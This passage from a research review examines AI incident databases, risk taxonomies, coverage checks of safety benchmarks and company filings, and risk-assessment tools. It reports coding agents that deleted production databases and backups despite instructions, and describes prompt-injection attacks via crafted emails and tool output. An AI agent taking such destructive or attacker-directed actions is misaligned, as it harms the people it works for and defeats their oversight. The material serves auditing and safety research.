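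The gap between researchers' lists and incident data on malicious use has therefore grown from 5 points to about 22, and leaving out socioeconomic harm now reduces it only to 19. The gap could have grown even if researchers were as attentive as before, because the repository keeps every framework it has accepted. A list from 2021 still counts as much as one from 2025, so the repository's overall shares change slowly when deepfake scams increase. An auditor who relies on the repository should also check recent incidents for harms that have become more common since researchers wrote their lists.

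### Complementary evidence or errors of attention

We would expect most of these differences even if nobody had overlooked anything. Developers see how a model fails in testing, researchers can describe harms that may take years to appear, and reporters mostly hear about harms after someone has suffered them. The sources therefore complement each other, but the share of a source's entries in each risk category is a poor basis for deciding how much of an audit to devote to that risk.

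Of the differences between the sources, developers' neglect of malicious use is the most likely to be an oversight. Chance or a few wrong labels can't explain a gap this large. But 4% is an average across very different models, most of which handle language, and the developer of a tool that classifies reviews as positive or negative has little reason to mention fraud. A fairer test would include only models that criminals could easily misuse.

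In Rao and colleagues' data, models that accept several types of input account for about 2% of the catalog's risks but 14% of its malicious-use warnings. This implies that roughly a quarter of the warnings about such models concern malicious use, which is similar to malicious use's share of incidents in January 2025. The estimate rests on fewer than 20 warnings, and a model that accepts images doesn't necessarily generate them. Still, it suggests that developers who write about risks may mention misuse when it is relevant to their model. Since about 85% of risk sections have no real content, missing warnings are a bigger problem than which subjects the rest cover.

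Reading more than one source is useful even when nobody is to blame for what one of them omits. Li and colleagues identified one harm that they had not found in earlier literature, in which AI-generated material overwhelms the people who have to sort through it. They counted 26 cases, including magazines that closed their online submission portals, and mention that the same could happen to job application portals. A hiring tool's model card would probably omit this risk because other companies' models write the applications. An auditor who knew of these cases could add a large batch of AI-written résumés to the test data and check whether qualified applicants still reach a recruiter.

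## Using incident records to find gaps in safety tests and company disclosures

Incident counts are a poor guide to priorities, but one well-documented case can be enough to show that a test is missing. Researchers can look for such gaps systematically with a coverage check. They sort incidents and a set of tests or warnings into the same categories, then look for categories that have incidents but no test or warning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), an early example, compares 320 incidents with AI companies' policies on reporting vulnerabilities. Three studies from 2026 use incidents to assess child safety, tests of AI agents and companies' warnings to investors.

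### Why coverage needs less data than a failure rate

An auditor needs only one reliable case of each type of failure to check whether a set of safety tests covers it. If a coding agent has deleted a company's database and the tests include no comparable task, the tests have a gap, even if many other deletions went unreported. Later reports can reveal more gaps. Public databases can't be used to calculate failure rates, however, because they lack complete counts of failures and figures on how much the systems were used.

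Researchers lose much of this advantage when they report the share of incidents that fall in a gap. Suppose a carmaker warns investors about crashes but not about bias, and a database has ten incidents of each. Half the incidents then concern an undisclosed risk. If news coverage adds 20 more crashes to the database, the share falls to a quarter, although the company has disclosed nothing new.

### Agent failures with and without an attacker

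In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected public reports about AI agents, meaning systems that use tools or act on somebody's behalf. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records dating from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a source and a quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

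The registry separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues class this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

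| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but this share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 31% without any agent becoming safer. The share also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involve realised harm, but this rises to 40% if the ten websites that supplied the most records are excluded. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors.

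They use it instead to check a benchmark. *InjecAgent* (2024) tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in text returned by a tool. It combines 17 ordinary tasks with 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues sorted these by "attack surface", the kind of product or component involved, and compared them with the registry's 12 surfaces:

| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases |
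|---|---|
| Workplace assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine | 0 |

Every case has an attacker, so the benchmark covers none of the registry's 92 failures without one.

The count of three surfaces is less reliable than it looks. All three totals are multiples of 62, so the count depends on how Kumar and colleagues classified only 17 tools. They acknowledge that the benchmark literally runs in one generic agent framework, which would count as a single surface.

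The count of 92 also overstates how many failures a benchmark like this could have covered. In 44 of them, the system that acted was a physical machine running on non-generative software. A fairer comparison is with the 38 failures in which a generative AI agent acted, 34 of which did real harm. That is still a clear gap, and it limits what an auditor can conclude from a good InjecAgent score. InjecAgent was designed to test hidden instructions, so the gap isn't a fault in the benchmark. Checking one benchmark from 2024 also can't establish that testers in general ignore these failures. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, for instance, includes an agent that deleted another team's file with no attacker involved.

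Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap by varying an agent's workload, permissions, surroundings and means of recovering from mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the kind of failure such tests should catch. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental-management company's database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. An auditor could give an agent a similar task on a dummy system, then check whether it asks before deleting anything and whether it can reach the backups.

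The registry also has weaknesses. One curator assigned the labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers searched in English. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in finding existing tests incomplete. The registry excludes non-generative tools that rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so it would not help with a hiring tool like Amazon's.

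### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could credibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. For each incident, two coders recorded one harm to the individual child, one harm to a wider population, and the failure most directly involved.

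| Main failure | What it includes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design and governance | Using AI where it is unsuitable for children, breaking rules, encouraging overreliance | 779 (59%) |
| Misuse | Using AI to do harm, or for purposes outside its scope | 297 (22%) |
| Technical failure | Unreliable or invented output | 196 (15%) |
| Privacy and data handling | Leaking private information | 59 (4%) |

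Jiao and colleagues conclude that model tests alone can't anticipate the harms that reporters most often document. In one case that supports this conclusion, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. A test of the detector alone would not reveal that this check was missing.

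The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on what the coders counted as a technical failure. For example, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a deployment failure, but a tester could have found it by telling the model that the user was 13. Tests of models could therefore catch more than the 15% of incidents in the third row. The coders' agreement on failures was also only moderate. It scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions. However, many of the disagreements were between categories in the same row, which would not change the row totals.

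Despite their title, Jiao and colleagues don't name or compare any benchmarks. Four recent ones allow a rough comparison:

- Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SproutBench*, assembled 1,283 prompts for three age groups from early childhood to 18.
- Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, assembled 500 prompts, some in the voice of a child and others in that of someone trying to exploit one.
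- Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, cover ages 7 to 11 and simulate conversations as well as single questions.
- *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 conversations in which a safe answer depends on what came before.

| Harm to the child | Incidents | Coverage in these benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 | Krishna-Kumar and colleagues exclude images and requests for sexualised depictions |
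| Sexual exploitation | 131 | They test related requests, such as help with grooming, in text only |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 | They and Xing and colleagues test emotional dependence on AI |
| Self-harm | 69 | Arif and colleagues have a category for self-harm and mental health |

These text benchmarks therefore cover the largest group of incidents least. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues left this group out partly because existing child-safety evaluations already concentrate on abuse material. Their comparison of four earlier child-safety benchmarks suggests a different gap. Three don't test for people who use AI to target children, and the fourth, SproutBench, does so only to a limited extent. None of the four benchmarks above would have caught the problem with the school's weapons detector either, because they all test language models.

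Harms that develop slowly are harder to judge. Two of the four benchmarks simulate long conversations and detect problems. Arif and colleagues found that answer quality fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale as conversations went on. But Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and a simulated conversation is presumably a poor substitute for months of use. Such cases are probably also under-reported, so the 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use do not justify giving dependence a low priority.

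### AI incidents and US securities filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checks whether these disclosures cover the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems reportedly caused.

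They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the filings into MIT's 24 subdomains. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa of 0.92 and 0.89). For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after the event, so they could assign one of four outcomes:

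| Outcome | Had the company disclosed this type of risk before? | Did it do so afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

"Afterwards" means in the next annual or quarterly filing, or in a special filing about the incident. A company that added the warning two years later would still count as having missed it.

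Two incidents from November 2024 involve Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of harmful AI content, so its disclosures covered this incident. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. No filing mentioned that type of risk, so this incident shows a gap in disclosure.

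Across all companies, the filings covered 67% of system failures, which include false information, security flaws and unreliable performance. They covered only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to shared sources of information, and concentration of power. This is probably because a crash or a faulty product can cost the company money, whereas a harm spread across society seldom gives any one person grounds to sue. Allmendinger and colleagues did not observe those costs, so they can't confirm this explanation. Leaving a risk out of a filing does not necessarily break the law, because the company may reasonably have judged the risk immaterial.

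### How the categories change the result

A check with 24 narrow categories will find more gaps than one with a few broad categories. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore repeated the match with MIT's seven domains, and again with a rule that any warning about AI harm would count:

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
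| Same subdomain (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The overall result holds up fairly well, since even the loosest rule leaves a quarter of incidents without a relevant warning. The contrast between system failures and social harms depends much more on the categories, shrinking from 65 percentage points to 25 with the seven domains and to 13 with the loosest rule. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that the seven domains are too broad, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots would then count as a warning about damage to the news media. Their objection seems right for the Turkish case. Still, the 2% figure depends on the narrow categories and needs that qualification when quoted.

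The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 29% of social harms matched an earlier warning, compared with 1% in the real data.

A match can also be very loose. Two language models checked 94 covered incidents, and each classified the company's warning as describing the right kind of harm in 89. But almost half of those warnings were general statements about AI. In 2018 Microsoft told investors that datasets might "contain biased information". This counts as covering a study in which Microsoft's emotion-recognition software rated Black basketball players' expressions more negatively than white players'. The warning is accurate, but it doesn't tell an auditor which product to test. The 50% of incidents with a matching disclosure is therefore best read as an upper limit.

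Companies rarely made their warnings more specific after an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add details of the technology, product or harm involved to its warning, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents. Filings missed 68% of the incidents from 2022 but only 26% of those from the first half of 2026, though this improvement probably reflects general concern about AI after ChatGPT's release. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year of their own incident of that type, so an auditor should not take a new warning as a sign that the company has investigated a failure.

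The sample leaves out most AI incidents because, in 6,771 of the 9,001, no company involved was registered with the SEC. OpenAI is excluded, although it is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of those matched to a registered company, often because nobody identified the company whose system the attacker used. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the 50% figure describes them much better than it describes a typical employer or hospital.

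### Unreported harms and poor tests

A coverage check based on incident records can find a gap only where somebody has reported an incident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously, which a search of public reports would probably have missed. In the securities study, two of MIT's 24 risk subdomains had no matched incidents, so a company's omission of those risks could not count as a gap. An auditor has to start from a risk repository to check coverage of such risks.

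Listing a risk category does not show that AI systems handle it safely. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, listed risks to children from five expert guides, then searched two incident databases for any the experts had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fell into categories the experts had already named. Kong then used 13 of the incidents, all concerning education, to write 65 unsafe prompts and tested them on three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that screens requests to AI models. Each version caught only about half. Some of the misses are debatable, since many of the prompts asked for help with cheating at school, which not everyone would expect a safety filter to block. But the incidents exposed a weakness, or at least a disagreement about what counts as unsafe, that a list of categories would not have shown.

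An auditor can therefore check whether a test would have caught the failure in the incident, which is a stricter standard than whether the category has a test. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool swaps men's and women's first names on otherwise identical résumés and finds no difference in their scores. The test belongs in the right category, unfair discrimination, but Amazon's tool could have passed it because the tool reacted to the word "women's" and to certain colleges, which the test leaves unchanged.

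## Studies of people and tools that assess risk with these records

Researchers have built tools that show these records to people who design, choose or assess AI systems. Experiments so far give good evidence that people like the tools and mixed evidence that the tools help them find more risks. No experiment has measured whether using the tools leads to fewer harms.

Most of the evidence comes from three tools. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested *Farsight*, which shows reports of past incidents to people writing instructions for a new AI application. RiskRAG, by Rao and colleagues, drafts a risk report for a model from other models' cards and from incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new products with past incidents that might happen again.

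| | Farsight | RiskRAG | RiskLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people like it? | Yes, more than a written guide | Yes, most preferred it to ordinary model cards | Yes, but they had nothing to compare it with |
| Did they name more risks? | Yes | Developers and designers did | They said so themselves |
| Did they name better risks, or argue better? | No difference found | Developers and designers argued better | They said so themselves |
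| Did fewer harms follow? | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

### Farsight: incident reports shown during design

Wang and colleagues built Farsight at Google for people who create applications by writing prompts for a language model. They first interviewed ten such people. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

Farsight works inside the software where people write prompts. It converts the prompt and more than 3,000 reports from the AI Incident Database into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then shows up to 30 reports whose embeddings are close to the prompt's. A language model also suggests how people might use the application and what harms could result.

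In the main experiment, 42 Google employees listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on a different application with one of three aids, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used each aid:

| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight without its interactive map of harms | +3.00 |
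| A written guide with a Microsoft workflow and a list of harm types | −0.14 |

Wang and colleagues assigned people to the aids at random, subject to availability, so Farsight probably did help them list more harms. It is unclear whether the benefit lasts, because everyone made the final list in the same session as they used the aid. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the guide tired some people, which would exaggerate Farsight's advantage.

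Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged the harms on the later lists to be no more likely or severe than those on the earlier ones. But the raters hardly agreed, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

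It is also unclear how much the incident reports contributed, because both versions of Farsight combined them with the language model's suggestions. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some working on a maths tutor saw general stories about chatbots inventing facts and found them irrelevant, and others didn't want to stop and read articles.

A classroom study comes closer to testing incident reports alone. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, had students explore the database in an 80-minute class and surveyed 30 of them before and after. Two-thirds said it made them more eager to take the course. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. The study had no control group and did not test whether the students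 became better at assessing risk.

Feffer and colleagues suspect that the many reports of self-driving car accidents caused the change in priorities. If so, browsing incident reports could make an auditor worse at some tasks. For example, someone about to audit a hiring tool might become less concerned about bias because reporters find crashes easier to cover.

### RiskRAG: risks borrowed from similar models

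Several Farsight users were uneasy about seeing a long list of harms with no advice on preventing them. RiskRAG adds that advice. Its name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes from them. It works in five steps:

1. It compares a description of the model with 2,672 model cards and 649 incidents, and retrieves the closest matches.
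2. GPT-4o extracts the risks, rewrites each as a short phrase that starts with a verb, and adapts it to the new model or drops it.
3. GPT-4o suggests realistic uses of the model and links the risks to four of the likeliest.
4. It collects mitigations from similar models' cards and links them to the risks.
5. It ranks a risk higher if the risk affects more of the uses, or if it comes from an incident.

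The second step can turn a developer's observation into a guess. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, a warning that a model underrepresents cultures using "non-English languages" becomes a warning about "non-Chinese languages" for a new model trained on Chinese text. The new warning is plausible, but nobody has tested the new model for this problem. RiskRAG also listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that can only read images. An auditor should treat RiskRAG's reports as lists of things to test.

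The ranking has a similar weakness, since it favours harms that reach the news. In Rao and colleagues' example, leaking personal data ranks above reproducing bias because the leak came from an incident. This order could easily be wrong for a hiring tool.

To check RiskRAG's output, Rao and colleagues used it to generate risks for 215 popular models and compared them with the developers' own warnings. With the settings they chose, RiskRAG found 75% of the developers' risks, but only 20% of the risks it generated matched one of the developers'. Many model cards are incomplete, so some of the other 80% were valid risks that the developers had not listed. The team read the results for ten models and judged most of the extra risks relevant, though some were repeats or applied only to a similar model.

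Rao and colleagues then asked 50 developers to email a manager for approval to use a model in hiring. The developers rated a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, they gave RiskRAG 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for its advice on reducing them, compared with 3.40 and 3.08 for the card. They did not find it significantly more relevant to the hiring task. The study measured the developers' opinions of the reports but did not score their emails.

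The final study did score what people wrote. Developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for describing photographs or subtitling speech. They made a first choice from short descriptions. They then read about a related incident, along with either RiskRAG reports or the models' own risk sections, and explained their final choice. Everyone did this once with each kind of report. Three of the researchers scored the explanations:

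| Result with RiskRAG | 38 developers | 40 designers | 37 media professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named more risks | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Proposed more mitigations | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Made a better argument | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Preferred RiskRAG | 58% | 63% | 70% |

Media professionals liked RiskRAG the most but were the only group that did not improve significantly on any measure, so a tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it improves people's work. Counting risks also favours RiskRAG somewhat, because readers given a longer list can copy more from it. The scores for argument are better evidence, because people score higher when they weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

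Rao and colleagues also conclude that RiskRAG made people more cautious. Participants' comments support this, but the measurements are less clear, because confidence fell after people read either kind of report and the extra fall with RiskRAG was not significant in any group. The study cannot show what incident reports add, because everyone read about an incident. It also cannot show whether anyone made a better choice, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs of models with no right answer.

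### How RiskLens matches products with incidents

Farsight looks for incidents with similar wording, which is how a maths tutor ends up with general stories about chatbots. RiskLens also compares specific features. Its data consist of 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products. GPT-4o describes each product and incident with one value for each of eight features, such as "healthcare" for application domain. RiskLens then calculates a relevance score:

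*relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × text similarity + b)*

Each *m* is 1 if the product and incident have the same value for that feature and 0 if they don't. Each *β* is a weight, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. These are the weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 |
| Application domain | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 |
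| Deployment setting | 0.859 |
| Output type | 0.762 |
| Target user group | 0.650 |
| Model class | 0.632 |
| Interaction (such as text or voice) | 0.489 |
| Text similarity | 0.503 |

Suppose an auditor enters a résumé screener built on a language model. An incident that matches only the screener's technology and domain gets 1.178 + 1.058 = 2.24 from the features. One that matches only the screener's output, users and type of interaction gets 0.762 + 0.650 + 0.489 = 1.90. If the two incidents' texts are equally similar to the screener's, the incident with two matches ranks higher than the one with three.

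The formula gives no credit for a near match. Amazon's hiring tool predates today's language models, so that incident would probably not receive the largest weight, even though its lesson about biased training data still applies. An auditor should therefore search by domain as well as read the top five recommendations.

### Who decided which incidents were relevant

The weights come from GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o rated each pair on six questions, including how well the context and application domain matched. Tang and colleagues then trained RiskLens to predict the average of the six ratings.

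The researchers then tested RiskLens on 50 new products against a simpler method that ranks incidents by text similarity alone. GPT-4o was also the judge, and the recommendations were not labelled by method. It chose RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge. On a sample of 150 products from the following 20 months, GPT-4o chose RiskLens 85.3% of the time.

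This test favours RiskLens, because Tang and colleagues had trained it to agree with the judge, GPT-4o. So they had one team member judge 50 of the pairs and another check the answers. The human choices matched GPT-4o's in 86% of those pairs, with a kappa of 0.71. If people disagreed with GPT-4o on 14% of all the pairs, and every disagreement counted against RiskLens, it would still win about 72% of the time. RiskLens therefore probably chooses better than text similarity. But the human judges were the tool's designers, and working auditors might look for different things in an incident.

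Tang and colleagues later added 13 features that users had suggested, such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and country. GPT-4o preferred this version to the simpler method in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%), up from 86.2% for the earlier version. The team had also told GPT-4o to judge by considerations that users had raised, so the rise could come from better recommendations, the new instructions or both. The new features cut the average squared error in predicting relevance ratings from 0.0324 to 0.0190, but the team did not have GPT-4o or people compare the two versions' recommendations directly.

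Some of the new features hardly affect the ranking. Participants stressed that laws differ between countries, but a match on country has a weight of only 0.087, so an auditor working under the EU's AI Act would have to check for legal differences by hand.

The suggestions came from a study of 21 graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. They each made a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and could then revise the plan. On average, they rated the later plan higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. The study had no comparison group and nobody else scored the plans, so the higher ratings could come from spending more time on the task. One participant made a comment that is still relevant to audits, saying that a risk rating had begun as a "gut feeling" and that the incident's sources made it easier to defend.

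### What working auditors use and lack

None of these experiments set out to recruit working auditors. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who conduct audits or build audit tools, and catalogued 390 tools. Nearly half of the tools help set or manage standards, and about 120 measure a model's performance. Only about 45, including the AI Incident Database, help auditors discover harms, and two help them communicate results.

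Ojewale and colleagues repeat the criticism that incident databases often contain little information about causes, but the auditors in their study complained mainly about access to companies' data. Some scraped websites instead and worried about being sued. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and finding useful measures in them, so even a perfect list of risks would save that auditor little time.

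The auditors also wanted consistent standards that still fit the system being audited. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools, such as IBM's software for measuring fairness, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. They also found no registry of audit reports. Such a registry might be more useful than another database of news, because without one an auditor of a hiring tool can't easily look up what others found in similar tools.

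Most of the interviewees worked in North America, and the others in Europe. More recent evidence is thin:

- Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 risk and safety professionals in early 2026 about their method for tracking trends in incidents. They report that 80% would apply it and 95% would use other people's results if the methods were sound. People often say such things to a method's designers, so this shows interest but not use.
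- *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that developers often overlook risk assessment early in a project and concentrate on testing later. This supports Farsight's approach of showing risks in software that developers already have open.
- *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gave audit records to four people who evaluate AI in online retail and asked what evidence they would need before acting on them. Four people can't represent a profession, but few other studies ask what it takes for a finding to lead to action.

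### Why nobody has shown that fewer harms follow

Farsight, RiskRAG and RiskLens may prevent harm, but no one has followed a product after its designers or auditors used one of these tools. A longer list of risks prevents harm only if somebody tests for those risks, finds a fault and fixes it. The nearest evidence is that the error rates of three companies' products fell after *Gender Shades* named them. However, that study published new test results and did not examine whether consulting existing records helps.

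A trial that directly tested whether using these records reduces serious incidents would have to be very large. Suppose one product in 100 causes a serious incident each year, and using the records halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could run a much smaller trial by counting the faults each team finds and fixes before release, since these are far more common.

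## Joining the records in one knowledge base, with a worked audit

An auditor using all three kinds of record has to search each one separately and work out how the results relate. A shared knowledge base would store those relations. Nobody has built a complete one, but several groups have built parts.

### Seven kinds of entry and the links between them

A knowledge base for audits needs at least seven kinds of entry: risk types, incidents, systems, model versions, datasets, tests and mitigations (measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful). Most of these entries already exist somewhere. The links between them are what auditors lack:

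| Link | What an auditor could find by following it |
|---|---|
| Incident to system | The product that reportedly caused the harm |
| System to model version | The model inside the product, and other products that use it |
| Model version to dataset | The data that the developer trained the model on |
| Test to model version or system | Who measured a fault, how, and with what result |
| Incident or test to risk type | Other cases and tests of the same kind |
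| Mitigation to risk type | Measures that might help |
| Mitigation to test | Whether anyone has checked that the measure works |

An ontology is a software-readable list of the kinds of entry in a knowledge base and the links allowed between them. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is one that suits this purpose. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRO and its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). AIRO has 56 kinds of entry and 61 types of link. For example, "hasModel" connects a system to its model, "hasVersion" to its version, and "hasRisk" to a risk. VAIR supplies 402 narrower terms, including 118 purposes for which people use AI.

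Golpayegani and colleagues tried both on an invented exam-monitoring tool and two real cases from AIAAIC, which now holds more than 2,200 incidents. In one of the real cases, AIAAIC0756, Uber used facial recognition to check drivers' identities. If the software failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and licences. Many of the reported failures affected drivers from ethnic minorities.

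AIRO separates the direct consequence of a risk from its impact on people. In a case like Uber's, the consequence could be a failed identity check and the impact could be a lost job. An auditor needs both, but a company's own list of risks might include only the consequence.

Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that three examples are a limited test of an ontology. They designed AIRO around the AI Act's rules for systems and left out its rules for general-purpose models. Even so, of the 63 works citing AIRO that they analysed, 22 had reused it.

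### Identifiers that survive a change of name

Both ends of a link need an identifier that stays the same. For example, the OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* page and AVID's own documentation list R0001 and R0002 as the reports behind AVID-2022-V001, the entry on gender bias in Google's 2018 language model bert-base-uncased. But the entry itself lists R0001 and R0003 (AVID, 2022), so an auditor who relied on the documentation could open the wrong report.

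Hugging Face now calls the model google-bert/bert-base-uncased, so an exact-match search for the name in the AVID entry could fail. The entry also doesn't specify a version of the model. The model's file history on Hugging Face contains 24 changes, one of them labelled "correct weights" (weights are the numbers that a model learns in training). That label appears beside a small configuration file, and the change may not have affected the model's behaviour. But the name alone doesn't show which files AVID's contributors tested. Hugging Face gives each change its own code, and an auditor should record that code along with the name.

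Web addresses can break, so AIRO and VAIR use permanent ones that redirect readers to the files' current location. A knowledge base should keep each incident's number from every source database and link numbers that refer to the same event. Merging the entries would make it harder to trace a claim back to its source.

### What a crosswalk loses

A crosswalk maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. IBM stores its crosswalks in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings format. Each row names two categories and the relation between them, such as an exact match, a broader category or a looser association.

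The type of relation between records matters. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which IBM's entry on hallucination lists two related risks, "confabulation" in a US government framework and "overreliance" in OWASP's list of language-model risks. Confabulation is another word for hallucination, but overreliance is something that users do. If software treated both as exact matches, it could link hallucination to OWASP's overreliance and then to MIT's category of the same name. The database would then classify a model's invented facts as a problem with its users.

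Crosswalks also lose detail when one category corresponds to several. AVID files its BERT entry under "group fairness", which could match either MIT's subdomain 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, or 1.3, unequal performance across groups. Someone has to read the entry to choose, and 1.1 fits better because the entry describes stereotypes. Converting MIT's categories to AVID's would erase the difference between 1.1 and 1.3.

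Some taxonomies are hard to map because they sort risks by different criteria. IBM sorts them by where they arise, such as in a model's input or output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that this suits developers but makes it harder to map the risks to the law, because regulators sort them by type of harm. Definitions of "risk" also differ. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the AI Act's definition covers only harm, while the one in the international standard on risk management covers any effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

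Fields can be as hard to match as categories. Agarwal and Nene found only six compatible fields in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database also records who was harmed, while AIAAIC includes the country, sector and purpose. A merged table with only the shared fields would lose most of what an auditor needs to find similar cases. It is safest to keep every original field and category, and to store the crosswalk beside them, labelled as an interpretation.

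### IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus

IBM has already joined several of these pieces in an open-source tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, since renamed AI Atlas Nexus. Bagehorn and colleagues wanted to help organisations that had sorted their AI systems by one taxonomy and could not easily adopt another. The version presented in *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) has nine taxonomies, including MIT's, and builds on AIRO's definition of risk.

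A user describes a planned application, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model suggests risks from the user's chosen taxonomy, and the user reviews them. For each risk, the tool shows related categories in other taxonomies, tests that might measure it, and ways to control it. The controls are either detectors, which screen a system for problems such as biased output, or recommended actions for staff.

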